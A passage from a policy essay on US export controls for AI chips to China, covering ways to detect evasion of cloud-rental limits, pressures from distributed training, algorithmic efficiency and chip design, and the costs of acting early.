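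| Headquarters and ultimate-parent test | Companies move headquarters or hold minority stakes | Money, managers and engineers stay in China | A second test based on who controls the company |

BIS could measure the sign in the first row if providers reported their rentals. Officials could count how many customers had 650 to 757 H100s and how many had slightly fewer or slightly more. A cluster of customers just below the limit would suggest that they were choosing how many chips to rent to stay under it. Economists use this method on tax returns. Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans' reported incomes clustered at the level that earned them the largest tax credit. A cluster of chip renters would help BIS choose which accounts to compare across providers, but it would not prove that anyone had broken the law, since renting 750 chips is legal.

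The fourth row needs more care. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries more as a clarification than as a new restriction. A control test would go further and cover companies that really are based outside China. Some founders leave China to find foreign investors or to escape Beijing's own rules, and treating them all as fronts would push away people the United States might want to attract.

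BIS also has to decide whether to publish its prepared responses. If Nvidia knew that bulk sales of workstation cards would trigger a cap, it might not design a card for that market. But buyers would also know to order before the cap took effect. Applying the cap to all deliveries after it took effect, including those for existing orders, would reduce the rush, though it would be hard on buyers who had already paid.

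### When the categories stop fitting

Some changes could undermine a boundary without anyone trying to evade it. The data-centre limit is based on the assumption that a large model needs many chips in one place or in closely linked places. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, and kept the chips busy 83% of the time. This strengthens the case for adding up a customer's rentals across unrelated providers, although the model was far smaller than those of the leading laboratories and the experiment does not show that they could train a frontier model this way.

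Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit everywhere at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the 757 H100s allowed under the limit could do a year from now what about 4,500 can do today. The estimate is uncertain, and some improvements only help very large training runs. But BIS will have to lower the limit to hold capability constant, even if nobody finds a loophole.

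Developers can also make a model more capable without one huge training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four ways around limits on training: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, adding parameters after the first round of training, and using more computing power when the model answers. The last method makes the total supply of chips for running models more important, including chips like the H20 that are poor at training.

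New chip designs could make the TPP formula less effective. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip that works with 2-bit numbers can do four times as many operations per second as one that works with 8-bit numbers and have the same score. Today's models usually lose accuracy at 2 bits. If developers solved that problem, a chip with the H20's TPP could do far more useful work. Faster optical links could also make chips in separate packages work like a single chip, which would weaken any per-package limit BIS sets.

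BIS does not have to write rules for all these possibilities now. It could assign someone to repeat a few tests each year, such as training a standard model on chips just below the limits and recording how long it takes. A sudden improvement would show BIS, before a Chinese company announced the same result, that a category was failing.

### The case against acting early

In 2022 BIS predicted that connection speed would be the chip feature that mattered most, and the prediction failed within months. A broader forecast could fail by restricting ordinary products. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under American limits on computer exports to dozens of countries, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. The limit was based on the assumption that only governments and laboratories would need such speed, which was no longer true.

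Broad rules also make it hard for honest companies to tell whether they are complying. After BIS warned in May 2025 about dealings involving Huawei's Ascend chips, industry officials said many companies selling uncontrolled goods could not tell whether a customer used the chips. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes one who said it was unclear whether "such routine transactions" could be violations. A large company can pay lawyers to find out, but a small one may turn the customer away.

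These costs are easier to justify when a mistake by BIS would be permanent. Once a chip or a lithography machine is in China, BIS cannot get it back, so a temporary ban may be better than waiting for proof. Waiting is safer with rented chips, because a cloud company can cut off access later if the evidence gets stronger.

Expiry dates on precautionary rules would limit the harm from bad forecasts, but only if BIS processes licences quickly. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters, more than half of respondents reported average review times of over 180 days. At that speed, a six-month licence requirement would lapse before many companies got an answer, so for them it would work as a ban.
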